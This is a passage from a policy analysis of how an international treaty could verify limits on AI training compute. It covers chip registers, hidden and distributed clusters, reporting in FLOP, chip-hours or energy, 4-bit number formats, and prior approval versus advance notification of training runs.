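Current methods are probably not exact enough to enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips over several months, and warn that methods based on sampling may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI ceiling. The methods look much more promising for limits of 10^25 FLOP and above.

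Finally, a register lets governments estimate how fast a state could break the limit after leaving the agreement. The five largest sites by compute on Epoch AI's list are all in the United States and hold about 4.85 million H100-equivalents in total. By the formula, they could together perform 10^27 FLOP in 2.4 days. Training a single model across five distant sites would take longer, but other governments would still have to plan for it taking weeks at most, so they would need to decide how to respond before any state left.

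These estimates go out of date quickly. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's list put Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, about 363,000 fewer than the later one. The added chips alone could pass 10^24 FLOP in about 46 minutes. This is one reason to require advance notice of chip transfers as well as regular updates, as the MIRI draft does.

### How complete could the register be?

The bound applies only to chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's public data to estimate how many chips might remain unknown. They report that Epoch AI identified the facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them known. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work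 could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten seem to have taken the 15% from one dataset and combined it with a larger total from another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. The "chips" in Koopmanschap and Barten's total are probably H100-equivalents too, since that is Epoch AI's usual unit. The percentage is also out of date. The five largest sites alone now hold nearly a quarter of 20.2 million, though the world total has presumably grown as well.

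Epoch AI was looking only for very large sites, so the figure doesn't measure what inspectors could find. Its researchers start from company announcements, news reports, existing databases and satellite images, and then look for permits and company disclosures. This works well for companies that like to publicise their data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying only on permits and company publications, and recommends satellite images as an independent check.

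The ownership figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* don't show who uses the chips, and most leading AI developers rent the chips they train on. Knowing that a cloud company bought 100,000 chips doesn't reveal which building they are in or which customer is using them. Epoch AI also lacks a full breakdown of its "Other" category, which mixes companies it knows well, such as Tesla, with owners it can't identify.

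Governments could do better with sales records, inspections and legal duties to report. Smuggled chips are harder to trace, because the last sales record may name a buyer who no longer has them. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them in one cluster could pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours.

The main text of the MIRI draft gives states 120 days to register every cluster above the threshold. Its appendix on finding chips is less optimistic:

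| Clusters above (H100-equivalents) | Inspectors have them under monitoring by | Time such a cluster needs for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

For clusters just above each size in the table, the deadlines follow the bound closely. If a cluster with slightly more than 1,000 H100-equivalents began a prohibited run on the day the agreement took effect, inspectors would be monitoring it shortly before it finished. A cluster of 5,000 could finish before inspectors arrived, because it needs only about 2.3 days and they might not reach it until Day 10. Starting with the largest clusters is still sensible, because most chips are in a small number of large facilities, but the register would be missing smaller clusters for two years. A state that wanted to hide a cluster would also not keep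 to the timetable.

### Hidden clusters and scattered ones

Satellites are the main tool for finding deliberately hidden sites without the host country's cooperation, but they may fail below about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size can fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, where cooling towers look out of place because only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can instead use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

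The number of places to check also grows quickly as the power threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Those counts leave out buildings not labelled as data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a secret data centre, which is feasible because there aren't many smelters. But millions of ordinary businesses draw 0.1 megawatts, enough to power 100 H100-equivalents.

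Whether hidden clusters matter depends mostly on the training limit. A hidden cluster just below 10,000 H100-equivalents would need over three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a register that is complete down to the size satellites can see would do much to enforce a limit at that level. The same cluster would pass a limit of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. Clusters between about 130 and 10,000 H100-equivalents are large enough to break this lower limit within three months and small enough for satellites to miss. More efficient chips will widen this range because they let a site with the same power hold more capacity. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold each year. Better algorithms may also lower the amount of compute that matters.

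Developers can also spread training over several sites, which weakens the bound further. Scher and Thiergart describe a run that needs 100,000 H100s, split across 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They expect such training to become practical at large scale, with a loss of efficiency that a government could accept. Their evidence is partly indirect, because academic groups had shown distributed training only at small scale and Google had trained its Gemini models across data centres joined by its own very fast network.

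If they are right, the capacity in the formula has to be the combined capacity of all the unregistered chips that one state or company can link, and the size of its largest hidden building matters much less. To keep 10^27 FLOP out of reach for a year, that total must stay below about 32,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.16% of the 20.2 million in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. For 10^24 FLOP, it must stay below 32 chips, which no search of buildings could confirm.

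Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory through each resale, and using searches for data centres as a supplement. Tracking works better for new chips than for those already sold. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator will choose the route least likely to be detected, so a scheme is about as reliable as its weakest check. If a state can keep a few thousand chips off the register, monitoring the registered ones more precisely will not stop it from passing 10^24 FLOP.

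## Should compute be reported in FLOP, chip-hours or energy?

The proposed limits are in FLOP, but nobody outside a data centre can observe FLOP directly. An inspector can work out chip-hours from the register, and an electricity company can measure energy use with the site's meter. An agreement could ask operators for any of the three, and the choice affects who can check a report and how an operator could mislead. Operators should probably report FLOP and chip-hours together, with energy readings from a meter they don't control.

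### What each unit measures

FLOP is the only one of the three units that inspectors can compare with the limit without conversion. The operator usually calculates it from the model's size and the amount of training data, so inspectors have to trust the operator about both. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model with 30 billion parameters, of which only about 3 billion are active for any one token. For a trillion tokens, the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP counting only active parameters and 1.8 × 10^23 counting all of them. The lower figure is correct for this model, but an operator who falsely claimed that an ordinary model used only a tenth of its parameters for each token could understate the run's compute tenfold.

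Chips can also count their own operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 already has counters for FLOP, memory access and power. NVIDIA built them for debugging, and anyone with firmware access can reach them, so Ansari considers them weak against an operator who wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that a tamper-resistant meter would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. Until then, FLOP figures will still come from the operators themselves, as they have under the compute rules of the European Union and the United States.

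A chip-hour is one chip allocated to a job for one hour. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, so Ansari rates this method as deployable now. Billing records miss chips that a company uses itself, but the register would cover them. Chip-hours also have a fixed total, so an operator who leaves some out of one job has to assign them to another.

However, chip-hours count an idle chip the same as a busy one, and a new chip does several times as much computation in an hour as an old one. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without seeing any code or data. The warning level would have to differ by chip type.

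Energy is power multiplied by time, and data centres measure it in megawatt-hours (MWh). A meter on the supply line can measure it without access to the chips, but the reading includes electricity used for cooling, which varies with the weather, and for every other machine in the building. An operator can also run chips slightly below full speed, which usually cuts power by more than it cuts speed. Ansari treats site power as a coarse proxy for FLOP and knows of no published study of how often it would wrongly flag other work as training.

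### One run in three units

Suppose an operator performs 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI ceiling, on H100s in 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) at 50% utilisation:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (rated speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds)

= 10^24 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 3,600) ≈ 280,000

To convert this to energy, inspectors need a figure for power per chip that includes the server, network and cooling. Scher and Thiergart estimate about 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip. Pilz and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists Colossus, the predecessor of Colossus 2, at 200,000 chips and about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The run would therefore use 340 to 420 MWh, roughly the annual electricity use of 40 American homes.

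A newer chip changes both conversions. The Blackwell chip in NVIDIA's GB200 systems performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. According to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), it is twice as fast in 8-bit formats and four times as fast in 4-bit ones. A rack of 72 chips draws roughly 120 kilowatts before cooling, so the table uses 2 kilowatts per chip, with utilisation kept at 50% throughout. In the last row, 15% of operations are also assumed to stay in 16-bit arithmetic, which cuts the speed-up from four times to about 2.8.

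| Chip and number format | Chip-hours for 10^24 FLOP | Energy (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 560,000 | 670–840 |
| H100, 8-bit | 280,000 | 340–420 |
| GB200, 8-bit | 110,000 | 220 |
| GB200, mostly 4-bit | 81,000 | 160 |

The same number of operations takes seven times as many chip-hours in the first row as in the last, and four to five times as much energy. A job reported only as 100,000 chip-hours could be anywhere from a fifth of the MIRI ceiling to above it. The register would narrow this range by giving the type of chip, but it wouldn't show which number format the operator used.

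### Which operations count?

Shorter number formats save memory and make arithmetic faster, but they are less precise. A 4-bit floating-point number can take only 15 different values. NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, recovers some of the lost precision by giving each block of 16 numbers a shared scale factor.

NVIDIA's researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in the 4-bit format NVFP4. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while an otherwise similar model trained in 8-bit arithmetic scored 62.62%. By the six-FLOP rule, the run took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, just under the MIRI ceiling.

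An agreement that converted everything to 16-bit operations might count each 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. The researchers kept about 16% of the model's main layers in 16-bit arithmetic, so this run would count as roughly 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP. With the same mix of 4-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, a developer could perform 2.7 × 10^24 operations before the converted total reached a ceiling of 10^24.

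Under the MIRI draft's counting rule, developers could not lower their operation count by using a format shorter than 16 bits. An inspector would calculate both the total number of operations in the format used and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, then take the higher figure. A 4-bit or 8-bit operation would therefore count as one, the same as a 16-bit operation. A 32-bit operation would count as about two, if "equivalent" refers to the number of bits.

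Counting a 4-bit operation in full slightly overstates its contribution to training. At the end of NVIDIA's run, the 4-bit model's loss (its average error at predicting text) was about 1.5% higher than the 8-bit model's. Early scaling measurements suggested that loss falls with roughly the 0.05 power of compute, which would mean the 8-bit model could have matched the 4-bit model's loss with about a quarter less compute. Agrusa and colleagues report smaller gaps of 0.8% to 1.2% relative to 16-bit training, on runs of a trillion tokens. On these figures, a 4-bit operation is worth perhaps three quarters of an 8-bit or 16-bit one, or a little more, so counting it as one operation is much more accurate than counting it as a quarter.

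The rule still leaves some questions for negotiators. "Equivalent" could refer to speed instead of bits, which matters because an H100 performs ordinary 32-bit arithmetic about 15 times more slowly than 16-bit. Chips can also train with integers, and a developer might argue that integer arithmetic involves no floating-point operations. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, avoided that argument by counting "integer or floating-point operations".

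It is also unclear whether inspectors should take the higher figure for the whole run or for each operation. Suppose a developer performs 9 × 10^23 operations, 80% of them in 4-bit arithmetic and 20% in 32-bit. For the whole run, this total is higher than the 16-bit equivalent, so the run counts as 9 × 10^23 and is legal. But if inspectors apply the rule to each operation, the 32-bit operations count double and the run comes to 1.08 × 10^24. Real runs use much less 32-bit arithmetic than this, so the difference would usually be small.

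Mixed formats are normal, however. When Agrusa and colleagues used NVFP4 in every main layer of a model with 8 billion parameters, training became unstable after about 300 billion tokens, and they had to keep the last 15% of layers in 16-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's researchers also suggest switching from 4-bit to 16-bit arithmetic near the end of a run to reduce the loss. Reports should therefore give the share of operations in each format, because inspectors can't do the conversion if an operator reports only "4-bit training".

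The counting rule also fits poorly with the unit that the MIRI draft uses for capacity. The draft rates chips by their 16-bit speed, or by speed multiplied by the number of bits. A GB200 chip is four times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, but this doesn't raise its rating by either measure, even though each 4-bit operation counts in full towards the ceiling. GB200s rated at 16 H100-equivalents in total, training mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 17 months, while 16 actual H100s training in 8-bit arithmetic would take two years. The newer GB300 is six times as fast in 4-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, so one chip is about 2.5 H100-equivalents by the first measure and 3.8 by the second. Rating each chip by its speed in the fastest format that developers can train in would remove both problems.

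### How the European Union has developers estimate compute

Developers in the European Union already have to estimate training compute because some duties under the AI Act depend on it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate it. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission uses them when it enforces the Act.

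The first method uses the hardware's capacity, utilisation and running time, multiplied together as in the earlier formula for a cluster's largest run. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 H100-hours, which is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at the 16-bit peak speed and 50% utilisation. With 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the same chip-hours would have given 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the MIRI ceiling.

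In the second method, the developer uses the model's architecture to calculate the operations in one full pass through the model, then multiplies by the number of passes. For many language models, this reduces to the six-FLOP rule, which counts six FLOP per parameter for each training token. The Commission's example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens.

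The hardware-based estimate of training compute is not always independent of the architecture-based one. Developers usually calculate utilisation by dividing the architecture-based estimate by the compute the chips could have performed at peak speed. If they then put that utilisation into the hardware formula, they get the architecture-based estimate back. To check one estimate against the other, an inspector would need to measure utilisation separately or assume a plausible value.

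The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their format. For the most capable models, it asks developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and generating training data that isn't publicly available. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and training separate reward models. For other models, developers count only the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates.

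Developers may also leave out recomputation. To save memory, they often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again when needed. Repeating every forward pass this way raises the work from six FLOP per parameter per token to eight. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would also leave out recomputation, according to its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, because it doesn't make the model more capable. The Forum would exclude discarded versions of a model as well.

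The MIRI draft defines FLOP by the "number of mathematical operations done", which, read literally, includes recomputation. A run that counts as 8 × 10^23 FLOP under the Commission's method could then count as 1.07 × 10^24 under MIRI's, which would make it illegal. The count tracks capability better if it excludes recomputation, but is easier to compare with the chips' own counters if it includes it. Either definition would work if everyone used the same one.

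Under the guidelines, developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, provided they document their assumptions. That margin is reasonable for a threshold that triggers extra duties, especially when developers must estimate compute before training ends, but it is too loose for a ban at 10^24 FLOP. With an error of 30%, a run reported at 8 × 10^23 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP. To be sure of catching every violation, inspectors would have to reject any report above about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

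The Frontier Model Forum is stricter about simplifications to the formula, accepting them only if together they change the total by less than 5%. But it is looser about utilisation. It allows developers to multiply chip-days by peak speed without adjusting for utilisation, which gives twice the true figure when utilisation is 50%. Such an overestimate is useful to an inspector, because a run that stays under the limit even at peak speed needs no further calculation.

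### Reporting in two units

If an operator reports both FLOP and chip-hours, inspectors can calculate the utilisation that the report implies:

utilisation = FLOP ÷ (chip-hours × 3,600 × rated speed)

Suppose the report lists 5 × 10^23 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic on 280,000 H100-hours. That implies a utilisation of 25%, which is low. The chips may have spent a lot of time waiting for data, or the operator may have lost work when machines failed. But the operator may have performed twice as many operations as it reported. To make the figures look normal, it would have to invent another job for half the chip-hours, and inspectors could ask for evidence of that job too.

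Honest operators also differ in utilisation. The same chip-hours yield a quarter more FLOP at 50% utilisation than at 40%. Comparing a run with the same operator's earlier runs on similar models would give fewer false alarms than comparing it with an industry average.

Energy meter readings provide a check on reported chip-hours. Dividing the energy used by the chip-hours gives the average power per chip. If an operator reports that 1,000 H100s were idle for maintenance while the site drew its usual 1.2 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the report is probably false, because idle chips draw far less.

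Energy use can serve as a check on reported compute only if someone measures the energy separately. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, notes that developers will need to track training compute anyway to derive energy consumption. An energy figure derived from compute will agree with the compute figure even if the compute figure is wrong. For example, Ansari gives the consumption of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, as about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, but the developers calculated their published total by multiplying chip-hours by each chip's rated 400 watts.

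Even an untampered meter can miss a small run at a large site. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 H100s use about 324,000 MWh in 90 days. As with chip-hours, a run of 10^24 FLOP would account for 0.13% of that, which is less than the error of a good commercial meter (about 0.2%). Meters on individual rows of machines would help, but inspectors would then have to check the wiring inside the building.

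A mismatch matters more if it could conceal more prohibited training. For a single declared run, inspectors can check how far the declared figure is below the limit. A run declared at 5 × 10^23 FLOP would reach the MIRI limit only if the true figure were twice as high, so a mismatch of 20% calls for a routine question. The same mismatch could put a run declared at 9 × 10^23 FLOP over the limit, which is only about 11% above the declared figure.

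Inspectors can convert a whole cluster's unexplained chip-hours into FLOP. Over 90 days, 1,000 chips supply 2.16 million chip-hours. If inspectors tolerated a 5% gap, the operator could leave 108,000 chip-hours unexplained. On H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, that is enough for about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the ceiling. On GB200 chips training mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, it is enough for 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so an entire prohibited run could fit into the gap.

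A fixed percentage is therefore a poor tolerance for unexplained chip-hours. It would be safer to set the tolerance in FLOP, convert it to chip-hours for each chip type at the fastest usable number format, and revise the conversion whenever new chips enter the register. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 GB200 chips, less than 0.4% of a quarter's chip-hours could go unexplained. With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, the share could be much larger. Even if inspectors could not account for 30% of the chip-hours on 100,000 H100s, the operator would need more than a year to complete a prohibited run in those hours.

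## Should large training runs be notified in advance or approved first?

Prior approval means a training run may not start until inspectors consent, while advance notification only requires the operator to announce the run beforehand. The MIRI draft requires approval, which suits an agreement to stop AI from becoming more capable. Notification suits governments that intend to keep training larger models but don't want to surprise each other. The United States and China are much closer to that position in late 2026, and the domestic rules tried so far have also required only notice.

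### How approval works in the MIRI draft

Suppose a French company wants to pre-train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 H100s, which would take about six days in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. A run of this size needs approval under Article IV, so the French government must report it to the inspectorate before training starts.

The report covers all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Instead of sending copies, the company can let inspectorate staff read the material at the data centre or by another secure method the inspectorate accepts. The staff read it under supervision, and a log is kept of who looked at what. They may ask for further documents, and they can refuse the run if the company doesn't give them enough access to the data.

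Two inspectors, one representing the United States and the other China, must then approve the run in writing. Both must be at the data centre, and either can refuse or demand changes. France has no equivalent power over American or Chinese runs.

The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques on the inspectorate's whitelist. Scher and colleagues define techniques broadly, to include model architectures, ways of selecting data, methods of dividing work among chips, and reinforcement learning algorithms. If the French company had invented a better way of adjusting the model's parameters, it could not use that method in this run until the inspectorate listed it. The whitelist also helps enforce the draft's ban on some AI research, because a novel technique in the code would be evidence that someone had done restricted research.

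Long runs rarely go exactly to plan, because machines crash and developers find faulty data halfway through. The inspectorate would therefore approve a set of small changes along with the run, and the company would report each change as it made it. The inspectorate could ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the part-trained model, during the run and for the finished model afterwards. If it found worrying abilities or behaviour, it could pause the run, or a whole class of runs, until it considered training safe to continue.

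Besides the exceptions to the ceiling described earlier, the inspectorate can apply a presumption of approval to smaller runs for safe uses. A hospital group, for example, could expect approval unless someone found a reason to refuse.

Article IV sets no deadline for the decision and provides no appeal. It lists poor access to data as a ground on which an inspector may refuse, but no others. The version in *If Anyone Builds It* handles delay better, because a developer can treat 30 days of silence as consent.

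### How long would approval take?

The smallest runs that need approval are tiny by commercial standards. Performing 10^22 FLOP takes about 2,800 H100-hours, which cost roughly $7,000 to rent in 2025. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would finish in under three hours, which could easily be less time than the two inspectors need to travel to the site. The draft also counts a large search for good training settings as a training run, so developers would need approval for some experiments as well as for finished models.

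If a pair of inspectors needed a week for each run, they could approve perhaps 45 a year, and 1,000 runs a year would require about 22 pairs. Resident inspectors would be quicker. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two at every US commercial nuclear plant, and large data centres could have them too. Approval would also be quicker for the many runs that repeat a method inspectors have already seen. A university cluster with 24 chips would probably still have to wait for a visit.

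Requiring notification delays training less than requiring approval, but it still causes some delay. If the agreement requires 30 days' notice, a team must wait 30 days after giving notice to start training, even if its data is ready sooner, but it at least knows when it can start.

### A rival's power to block

Each inspector can stop the other country's runs without giving a reason. MIRI's researchers can accept this because they think too little training is much safer than too much, but harmless projects would suffer. A Chinese inspector could hold up an American drug company's run to help a Chinese competitor, and the American inspector could retaliate.

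The power to refuse training runs is tolerable because the ceiling is low. Every ordinary run that needs approval in the MIRI draft is less than a third of the size of the one that produced DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, so a refusal would usually cause the other side expense and inconvenience rather than weaken its strategic position. If an agreement set the ceiling at 10^27 FLOP and required approval from 10^25, the same power would extend to each country's best new models. Each government would have a strong reason to refuse the other's runs, so neither would be likely to sign. Having developers report to a regulator in their own country, as Aguirre proposes, avoids the foreign veto, but the other country then has to trust that regulator.

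Negotiators could limit the power to block training runs by listing the permitted reasons for refusal and letting a third inspector settle disagreements. Both changes would make approval more predictable for developers, but they would also weaken the assurance the arrangement is meant to give, since a government might be outvoted on a run it considered dangerous.

### Notice without consent

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine about security policy, describes a binding notification system between the United States and China. Developers would have to declare in advance any run above an agreed compute threshold and let monitors follow it. Declared runs could be any size, but failing to declare a run above the threshold would be a violation even if the model were harmless.

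National laws would require AI developers, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. It could ask for access to a site if something looked wrong.

MIRI's suggested path to an agreement includes a weaker form in its second stage, when the United States and China notify each other before major training runs and before major deployments, which the approval procedure in Article IV doesn't cover. Once a year they exchange confidential information about their most consequential AI systems, including each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, but not its parameters or algorithms. The two governments don't test ways of verifying chip use until the third stage, so at first each would have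 to rely on the other's word and its own intelligence services.

Missile launches are a precedent for giving notice without asking for consent. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead, giving the launch site and the area where the missile would land, but neither could forbid the other's launches. They sent the notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), grew out of the hotline set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

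One day's notice was enough for missile tests because it was meant to keep the other side from mistaking a test for an attack. A government that learns of a large training run may want to strengthen its computer networks, question the other government or speed up its own programme, all of which take months. The run itself gives it little extra time, since 10^26 FLOP takes about 12 days on 100,000 H100s and could in theory take 19 hours at a site with the capacity of Colossus 2. A useful rule would therefore have to require at least several weeks' notice, which developers would need to plan for.

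Notification also exposes less of a developer's methods. Inspectors can't check code against a whitelist without reading it, whereas a notice could give only the cluster, start date and estimated FLOP. Monitoring the run would reveal more, and a rival could use a series of notices to estimate when to expect the next model. But developers under the MIRI draft should have fewer secret methods to lose, because they could train only with listed techniques.

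### What if a run outgrows its estimate?

Developers often extend a run because the model is still improving. Article IV doesn't directly address an approved run that exceeds its estimate but stays below the ceiling. Training on more data would presumably count as a change to the procedure, so the company would need new consent unless the change was on the inspectorate's list of pre-approved changes. It would be simpler for the inspectorate to approve a maximum number of FLOP instead of an estimate, so that the company knew where to stop.

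When a run reaches the ceiling, the state has to report and halt it, and only the inspectorate can allow it to resume. The state may find it hard to act in time. If a developer had approval for 8 × 10^23 FLOP on 10,000 H100s and kept training past that total, the run would pass the 10^24 ceiling in less than six hours. A daily report would probably arrive too late, so inspectors would need a running count of FLOP or software that ends the job at the approved total.

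Overruns are also a problem at the lower threshold. A developer who expects to use 8 × 10^21 FLOP doesn't have to report the run. If it grows past 10^22, the developer can't comply by reporting late, because the report was due before the run began. Careful developers would apply for approval whenever a run might come close to the threshold, which would add to the inspectors' work.

Under notification, a developer can correct the compute total it reported and continue training, so the main problem is how soon it must send the correction. The European Union gives developers two weeks to notify it after they know that a model will pass its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In two weeks, 100,000 H100s can perform 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 12 times the threshold. An international rule could instead require developers to file a new notice before a run exceeds the total stated in the previous one.

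### Warning or restraint?

The August article in War on the Rocks calls warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap" but a useful one, because it reduces the harm from surprises without requiring anyone to stop. Warning suits two governments that both expect to go on developing AI and doubt that a small lead would turn into a lasting monopoly. Each must also think that an emergency effort to catch up with a secret project would be worse than giving up its own secrecy.

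If a large enough lead would be decisive, the country that is behind would still welcome warning, but the leader would give up part of its advantage by providing it. The United States is slightly ahead. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. But the reasoning in War on the Rocks suggests that a close race could also help cooperation, since neither side can be sure of keeping a lead.

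Restraint requires more, because both governments have to prefer that nobody trains a certain model, even if they could have trained it first. A government that shares MIRI's fear of superintelligence loses little by letting a rival's inspector block a training run. A government that sees AI mainly as a contest to win has little reason to agree, and Trump's remark in November that whoever wins SI wins suggests he sees it that way.

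Requiring approval also takes much stronger verification than requiring notice, because an undetected run could do more harm. If a state fails to detect one large run under an agreement meant to give warning, it suffers a surprise that it might have suffered anyway. Under an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence, that run could be the one that produces it. Governments faced a similar question about verification in the test ban negotiations of 1963, because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept rather than a technical calculation. They ended up banning other tests and leaving underground ones out.

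MIRI's researchers treat advance notice as a step towards restraint. Notices would give both governments practice with the reporting system and show inspectors what ordinary runs look like. But notification could also become a substitute for restraint. A War on the Rocks article on confidence-building warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself, and developers would keep training larger models in the meantime. Voluntary measures are also easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Even so, if a country suddenly stopped announcing its training runs, that would give the other side some warning.

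### What domestic notification rules have shown

The European Union and the United States have both tried to make developers tell the government about large training runs.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | More than 10^25 FLOP of training | Two weeks after the developer reaches the threshold or learns that it will | Applies since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
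| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | More than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences), or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Continuing reports, starting within 90 days of the order | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| US Commerce Department's proposed rule (September 2024) | A run above 10^26 operations or a cluster above 10^20 per second, under way or planned within six months | Every quarter, then 30 days to answer follow-up questions | Never made final |

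European legislators assumed that developers know about a large run well in advance, because training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute at the start, according to the reasoning reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notification has to include the estimated compute and how it was calculated. Developers can start the run and release the model without waiting for an answer.

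A model that passes the threshold is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties. The developer can dispute this when it notifies, and if the Commission rejects its argument, it can ask for a reassessment after six months with new evidence (European Commission, *Article 52*). If a developer doesn't notify, the Commission can classify the model anyway (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). That gives developers some reason to notify, but only if the Commission would otherwise find out about the model. By December 2026, the Commission had held enforcement powers for only four months, so there is little evidence yet of how the rule works when a company is reluctant to comply.

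The American order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers had to report current and planned training, how they protected it from intruders, who held the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department was using these powers. As far as public estimates show, hardly any model passed 10^26 operations while the order was in force, so the reporting requirement was barely tested.

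The Commerce Department's proposed rule would have required quarterly reports from about 15 companies at most, by the department's estimate. A company that decided on a run just after one deadline could have finished it before the next, and the government would have learned of it afterwards. The requirement to report plans six months ahead would have caught most large projects, which take longer than that to prepare. But the public comment period closed only three months before Trump revoked the order behind the rule. A treaty would be harder to undo, although a president can also withdraw from a treaty.

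More recent American proposals focus on risks and safety incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). The AI laws passed by California, New York and Illinois also cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

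CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the block. Under Article IV, by contrast, a Chinese inspector could stop an American training run before it started, without having to show that it posed any risk.

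International notification would have to build on domestic rules like these. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that before the new US–China incident channel can work, both governments need to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. The same is true of training runs, because the US government can't reliably notify China of runs that American companies don't have to report to it.

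## What would operators report about each workload, and how could inspectors check it?

The MIRI draft lets the inspectorate ask for workload declarations but does not specify what they must contain. Verification researchers mostly want the same information, enough for an inspector to repeat part of the computation. Baker and colleagues would have operators declare the model, data, code, some intermediate results and how fully they used the hardware.

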